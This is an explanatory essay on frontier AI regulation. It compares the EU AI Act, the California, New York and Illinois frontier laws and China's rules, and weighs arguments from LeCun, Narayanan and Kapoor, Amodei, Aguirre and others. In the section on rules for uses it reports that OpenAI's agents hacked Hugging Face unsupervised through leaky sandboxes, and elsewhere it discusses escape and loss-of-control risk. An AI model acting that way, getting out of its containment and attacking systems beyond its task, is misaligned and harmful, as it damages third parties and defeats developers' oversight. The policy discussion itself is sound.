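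Every developer of a frontier model must publish a report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A catastrophic risk is a risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Whether the law covers a model thus depends on the model's breadth and training, but the developer must look for a short list of dangerous abilities.

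The California legislature noted that smaller developers' models might pose catastrophic risks in future, and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend any updates to these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act applied to AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also applied to smaller models trained on the outputs of such a model, if that training cost more than $5 million. This version did not require a model to be general. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definitions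 of foundation model and frontier model almost word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York narrowed its law to general models within a few months. A model that only forecasts the weather, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $150 million, would have counted as a frontier model under the first version of the law. It would not under the amended version, because it wasn't designed for generality of output. The change had nothing to do with evidence about how models handle unfamiliar tasks.

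Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The bill text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same three conditions and 10^26 threshold, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted law closely follows the other two states' definitions. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit for large developers from 2028.

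Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models so far exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations, though analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The same law firm describes a federal executive order that sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models. The order sets no computing threshold and leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

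### A lower threshold for biology

The 10^26 figure comes from an earlier federal order, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

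The order's drafters evidently thought that a specialised model could be dangerous even if it was much smaller than the largest chatbots. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The three states kept the order's higher threshold but left out the biological one.

### Services to the public in China

China regulates generative AI mainly as a service. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who uses the technology to offer text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in mainland China. They don't apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public there.

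The Measures set no threshold for computing power or range of tasks. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The provider of a small chatbot with a large audience can therefore have more duties than the developer of a far more capable model used only in a laboratory.

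### Four invented models

The four models in the table are imaginary. The protein designer was trained mainly on biological sequences and outputs only new ones, for sale to drug companies. The transcriber turns speech into text. The large chat model has 400 billion weights, as in the earlier example, and the small one has a billion weights and was trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens. All four are on sale in the EU and belong to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so that revenue doesn't affect the comparison.

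| Rule | Protein designer, 2 × 10^24 FLOP | Speech transcriber, 3 × 10^23 FLOP | Chat model, 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Small chat model, 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | Probably not: no language, images or video | No: one kind of task | Yes | Probably not: below the indicator |
| EU: presumed systemic risk | No | No | Yes | No |
| EU: high-risk system | Depends on the use | Depends on the use | Depends on the use | Depends on the use |
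| California, New York and Illinois: frontier model | No | No | No: half the threshold | No |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Yes: biological threshold | No | No | No |
| China: generative AI service | No: not offered to the public | Debatable | If offered to the public there | If offered to the public there |

The protein designer used 20 times as much computing as the biological threshold in the revoked order, yet none of the current rules for models in the table clearly applies to it. The Commission could still argue that a model with many uses in biology is general-purpose, because the indicator isn't final. Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of the inputs and outputs to consider, but only for deciding whether a model already classed as general-purpose has systemic risk.

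The large chat model is subject to the EU's strictest rules for models but to none of the frontier rules in the three states. If its developer used slightly more than another 5 × 10^25 operations to train the same model with reinforcement learning, the total would pass 10^26 and it would become a frontier model. Computation used to answer questions doesn't count towards the total, so the amount of search that OpenAI's o3 did on each ARC-AGI puzzle wouldn't affect its status, although it greatly affected its score.

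The small chat model is the hardest case. It has the billion weights that recital 98 treats as a sign of generality, and its 1.7 trillion tokens of training data are certainly a large amount. But its training used only a tenth of the computing in the guidelines' indicator, because it was trained on far less text than developers now use for models of that size. That amount of computing is also exactly the figure in the Commission's draft. Recitals and guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's courts could settle whether the model counts as general-purpose. In practice, how it is used may matter more. If an employer in the EU builds a system on it to rank job applicants, that system will have to meet the high-risk requirements from December 2027.

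### Ability outside the training data

None of these definitions requires a model to cope with anything its training didn't prepare it for, though a few phrases come close.

Under the AI Act's general definition, as reproduced by the software company INNOQ, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", the definition covers models with fixed weights as well as models that keep learning. The word "adaptable" in the American laws is also broad, since a model is adaptable to a task if its developer can fine-tune it for that task with thousands of new examples.

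Annex XIII comes closest to premise 3. When the Commission decides whether a general-purpose model has systemic risk, it can consider the "number of tasks without additional training" and the model's "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks". These correspond roughly to Chollet's two contrasting definitions of intelligence, skill and the ability to acquire it. An ARC-AGI-3 score would be relevant evidence of adaptability. But the Commission may weigh it against other criteria, such as autonomy and access to tools, and no such evidence is needed for a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which is presumed to have systemic risk.

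Even if all three premises are true, a leading LLM is therefore still a general-purpose AI model under EU law. The Act uses "generality" to mean how many things a model does competently, and the argument for narrowness includes the concession that an LLM does many. Conversely, a model that trained only on small games, with 10^22 FLOP, and then learned every new game faster than people do would score well on Chollet's measure but would probably be too specialised to qualify under Article 3(63).

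Retrieval does matter in one place in the American laws. All three states exclude from catastrophic risk any information that is already publicly accessible in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. If Chollet were right that a model is a kind of database, and everything in it were public, much of the help it could give a weapon maker would fall under this exclusion. But the laws compare the information with public sources, not with the training data. A recipe that a model copied word for word from a private laboratory notebook would still count as a risk, and so might one that it assembled from 50 published papers, none of which contained the whole method.

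## Whether rules should target general or specialised capability

The EU, the three American states and China regulate different things, and experts on AI policy disagree about which approach is right. The experts don't split according to whether they think models are narrow or general. Two of the best-known critics of rules for models describe AI as a general-purpose technology, and some supporters of the strictest limits want more specialised AI.

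### Rules for uses

LeCun has long wanted governments to regulate what people do with AI. Shortly after the EU proposed its AI Act, The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021) quoted him as favouring "regulating a particular application rather than a technology". According to TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*, he later told Wired that regulating research and development makes no sense. He added that industries such as pharmaceuticals already have strict rules that also apply when they use AI. For example, a company that designs a drug with AI still has to run clinical trials.

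LeCun also thinks that current models aren't very capable. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that outside mathematics and software development, AI only replays accumulated human knowledge, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said such systems aren't clever enough to control humanity, and he opposed slowing their development. His argument is close to premise 2 followed by the regulatory inference, but his exception for software is a large one, because a model that goes beyond existing knowledge in software may also find new ways to break into computers.

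The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend a similar policy, even though they expect AI to become far more advanced. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from how people deploy it.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an attacker who uses AI to trick a company's employee into revealing a password. The attacker collects public information about staff, picks a target, has a model write a persuasive email and then uses the stolen password. The model has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Blocking all persuasive emails would take a useful tool away from honest businesses, but allowing them will sometimes help criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore rely mainly on email filters, browser warnings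 and staff training, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

They are also wary of lists of high-risk fields. In insurance or hiring, one AI system may decide people's cases while another only reads scanned forms, so the risk can vary more within a field than between fields. People will also invent uses that no list contains. The legal review site Jotwell points out that their case doesn't extend to laws about present harms such as deepfakes.

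Rules for particular uses can miss harm that a model does before anyone has put it to use. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing them. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He said that the agents did what OpenAI had asked, but that their sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running software) were "leaky and horribly designed". If he is right, the remedy is a rule about how developers contain their models, since a rule about a use such as hiring or medical diagnosis would not have helped.

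LeCun also said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. But aviation authorities approve an aircraft's design before it carries passengers, whatever routes airlines plan to fly. His comparison therefore supports regulating models at least as strongly as it supports regulating their uses.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* raises a broader objection. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, after which today's assumptions about what it can't do would no longer hold. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations don't hand important decisions to a system until it has proved reliable in less important ones. That is a good reason to expect banks and hospitals to change slowly, but it offers little reassurance about attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a May 2026 follow-up, the Knight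 First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that attackers don't need to wait for an organisation to adopt anything.

Narayanan and Kapoor would counter attackers through resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed people for years and are free to download, yet defenders have gained more from them than attackers have, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. In the early days of the internet, though, 15-year-olds could for a time bring down leading shopping sites, until browsers, operating systems and patching improved. Narayanan and Kapoor expect another difficult transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at risk.

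### Rules for the most capable general models

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues made the early case for regulating the models themselves. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release, that developers can't reliably prevent a released model from causing harm, and that models can spread quickly once someone publishes, copies or steals them. They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and a regulator with the power to enforce the standards, possibly through licences.

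Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Anderljung and colleagues that nobody can list all the uses of a general model in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a developer can't manage the risks of every use, while Anderljung and colleagues conclude that somebody should test the model before release, because every later product inherits its abilities. These conclusions can both be right, since a developer that can't foresee a particular fraud can still measure how much a model helps a beginner break into a computer. LeCun told the US Senate in 2023 that AI would have many uses, "some predictable and some less so" (LeCun, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*), which is a problem for the view that rules should cover only uses.

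The best-known current proposals come from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares legislatures to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. In four years, he writes, models went from barely being able to program to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, and they made similar gains in biology and physics. Legislators who wrote a separate rule for each field would struggle to keep up with one model that improves in all of them. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wants rigorous testing of frontier models, as with cars, aircraft and drugs, and a ban on releasing those that fail.

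Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, sets out five principles for a law:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model for risks in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release.
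- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to help develop later ones.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His proposed tests check for dangerous abilities and don't require anyone to predict what customers will do.

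Critics object that Amodei has a financial interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), responding to an earlier essay, notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. In 2023, LeCun was blunter about supporters of regulation. "They want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety," he said, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. Regulatory capture here means rules that serve the regulated companies by keeping out competitors.

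Amodei answers the charge of regulatory capture by saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and obeying the new law would not protect a company from being sued (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that wanted only to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite. Still, sincere proposals can favour large companies. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that start-ups dispute the claim that revenue thresholds of $500 million spare them the cost of compliance.

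Narayanan and Kapoor object that restrictions don't last. The techniques for building models are well known, and models that anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best. To keep an ability scarce for longer, a government would have to restrict downloadable models and perhaps even paid access to others, and each new technology would bring similar demands. They recall that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

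Amodei would slow the spread by blocking chip exports to China, protecting companies' weights from theft and cracking down on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). But even supporters expect modest results from the waiting period. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives very uncertain estimates of the delay it would cause: about two months for the full automation of AI research, and three and a half to five months for the automation of nearly all office work.

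The two sides roughly agree on how much time such measures would gain. Narayanan and Kapoor even accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. The value of two extra months depends largely on whether hospitals use them to repair their software.

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks Amodei asks for too little. His group believes that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, which would require an agreement with China. So it thinks companies should pause their AI research while governments negotiate. Lifland also warns that risk assessment can't yet establish which models are safe, so people will contest any decision to block one. He would still rather have a government make that decision than the company that hopes to sell the model.

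### Dangerous abilities in narrow models

A third group would regulate dangerous abilities wherever they occur, and biological design tools are their main example. Scientists train these models on data such as DNA or protein sequences, and use them to predict what a molecule does or to propose new ones. The tools help develop medicines and industrial enzymes, but some could also help a malicious person make something harmful. A law limited to general models would probably miss them, and a list of risky uses might too, because drug research is a legitimate use.

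The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an assessment that rated 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools as having high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open. It also cites a survey of 375 tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards. Proposed safeguards include testing the riskiest tools before release, giving access only to vetted researchers, keeping the most hazardous data out of training, and checking orders for synthetic DNA.

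Keeping data out of training works as a safeguard only if premise 2 is at least roughly true. The Arc Institute released Evo 2, a model of genomes, in 2025. Its developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data, and the model did poorly on such viruses, as intended. In this case, the narrowness that sceptics complain about makes the model safer. But the developers also published the model's weights, so other people can train it further on data they choose. Excluding data is also a weaker safeguard for a model that can pick up new tasks from its prompt.

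The main objection is that regulation would hinder science. Many biological tools come from university laboratories, and some are small enough to train cheaply, so a computing threshold low enough to include them would burden a great deal of harmless research. The danger may also be less than it seems. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a report from the US National Academies, found in March 2025 that no available tool could design a new virus from scratch. Supporters of regulation can reply that such findings soon go out of date. By September, researchers had used genome models to design working viruses, though these infect only bacteria.

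A cheaper measure is to focus on the step where a design becomes a physical substance. Narayanan and Kapoor, who advise placing defences downstream of the models, also recommend screening DNA orders, because it helps whether or not the customer used AI. But screeners need to know what the AI tools can do. In *Science*, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) reported that screening software missed some hazardous AI-redesigned proteins, and that updated versions caught most of them. The researchers could strengthen the screening only because they had tested what the models could produce.

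### Limits on autonomous general systems

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes restricting AI systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable all at once. He thinks the danger lies in this combination. A system that lacks one of these properties is easier to keep as a tool. AlphaFold is extremely capable but works only on proteins, and a driverless car acts on its own but only drives.

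Aguirre proposes limits on the computing power used to train or run a model. He would also make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable, so that a victim would not have to prove carelessness. Developers of more limited systems would face milder rules. The difference in liability would give companies a financial reason to build specialised tools.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler described how people might get the benefits of general intelligence from comprehensive AI services, a large collection of services that each have a limited task, including some that develop new services. To plan a hospital, for example, one service might draw the building, another estimate its cost and a third look for mistakes, while people choose between the plans. AI could speed up AI research in the same way, without any single system that improves itself or pursues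 goals of its own.

If Drexler is right, a set of narrow systems can together perform a general range of tasks. That is attractive for safety, but it makes Aguirre's line hard to draw. A developer can connect specialised models with ordinary software, and a chat model that only answers questions becomes an agent once a program carries out its answers and feeds back the results. A regulator who examined only the weights would find no difference between the chat model and the agent. The rule would have to cover the whole system, including the software around the model and the system's access to bank accounts, laboratories or other computers.

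Companies also have strong reasons to build the combination that Aguirre wants to restrict. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents will outcompete tools because they can gather the information they need and act without waiting for a person. Aguirre would reply that this is why a law is necessary. Society has often given up some efficiency for safety, and liability would make companies pay for risks that now fall on others.

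It is unclear how much efficiency Aguirre's policy would give up. It would give up little if specialised systems outperform general ones, as Goldfeder and colleagues expect, but one general model is often more convenient than 50 separate ones. Amodei's waiting period is a similar but more limited restriction, since it temporarily bars the use of the most capable models for AI research while allowing their use for other tasks.

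### Does narrowness favour rules for uses?

The argument that rules should target uses because models are narrow conflates two meanings of "narrow". A model may be narrow because it fails on unfamiliar cases, or because it does only a few things. A regulator can easily write rules for a model that does only a few things, but an LLM does a great many things, even if it handles unfamiliar cases badly.

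Narrow systems can also do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from Epic, an American health-records company, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The tool was trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. That information would not be available when a warning was most useful.

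They also mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs on trading, such as automatic halts. In both examples, the obvious remedy is to regulate how the system is used, so LeCun's approach suits narrow systems well. But these rules are necessary because narrow systems fail, so the rules are no reason to regulate AI less.

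If models work only near their training data, they need closer control in deployment. Suppose a diagnostic model is wrong on 1% of familiar cases and 40% of unfamiliar ones. If 2% of the cases in the developer's tests are unfamiliar, its overall error rate is about 1.8%. At a hospital where 30% of cases are unfamiliar, the same model's error rate is nearly 13%. The hospital would have to test the model on its own patients, track its errors and send unusual cases to a doctor. It would also need the developer to explain what the training data covered, so the developer would have duties as well as the hospital.

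Breadth does not make a model dangerous. A small chat model on a phone can answer questions about cooking, tax and football, and would count as general under Agüera y Arcas's definition, but it may be too weak at all of them to do much damage. The danger depends more on how good a model is at particular things, what it has access to and whether anyone checks its actions. That is why Amodei's tests target abilities in biology and cybersecurity. Breadth matters mainly because it makes a model's uses hard to predict.

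Whether rules target general or specialised capability matters more if models can adapt to new tasks, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. A regulator might approve a model for 20 harmless tasks, such as writing emails or summarising public profiles. There are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, ways to carry out five such tasks in a row, and some of these sequences might amount to a fraud like the one Narayanan and Kapoor describe. No regulator could review them all, and criminals don't apply for approval. Checks limited to approved uses can also miss changes in a model's other behaviour, like those that followed GPT-4o's training on bad car advice.

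So the inference fails whichever side is right about premise 2. Brittle models need strict rules for their uses and some duties on their makers, while adaptable models need tests that don't depend on a list of uses. Rules for uses work best where a regulator can name the use beforehand and identify the organisation responsible for it, as with hiring software or a sepsis alarm. They work poorly against attackers and for accidents inside an AI company, the cases Anderljung and Amodei worry about most.

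### Facts, values and costs

Some of these disagreements are about facts that researchers can check, such as how many months pass before a downloadable model matches the best private one, whether losses from cyberattacks rise when new models appear, and how much performance a company loses by using specialised systems. Better evidence on these points should change people's minds about Amodei's waiting period or Aguirre's limits.

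Lawmakers may have to act before anyone knows whether AI will soon improve itself without human help. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may turn out to be zero. They also refuse to base policy on estimates of its probability, because there are no similar past events from which to calculate one. Lifland's group would prevent the development of AI that might threaten humanity's existence until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. More data on current models wouldn't fully resolve the disagreement, because the two sides also disagree about which side should have to prove its case.

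The disagreement is partly about values. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A supporter of limits can answer that a company that risks other people's lives also imposes its beliefs on them. LeCun puts great weight on access to knowledge. When the United States blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, he compared the decision to banning the printing press, according to Kitson's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). Amodei gives more weight to keeping authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, which is one of his reasons for rejecting the pause that Lifland wants.

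The remaining disagreements are about the burdens of regulation and who should bear them. Rules for frontier models fall on a few rich companies, but such rules could raise barriers for competitors and delay useful products, including medicines. Rules for biological tools would fall largely on universities. Resilience costs AI companies nothing, but governments, hospitals and schools would have to pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government has done little of this work and isn't good at it, and they think that is one reason restrictions on companies look tempting.

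A government can use more than one approach. A framework from Anthropic (2026) combines duties on frontier developers with public spending on resilience, and its summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would leave matters such as child safety and consumer protection to the states. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements for developers, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The two sides disagree most about whether a government should be able to stop a company from training or releasing a model before the model has harmed anyone.
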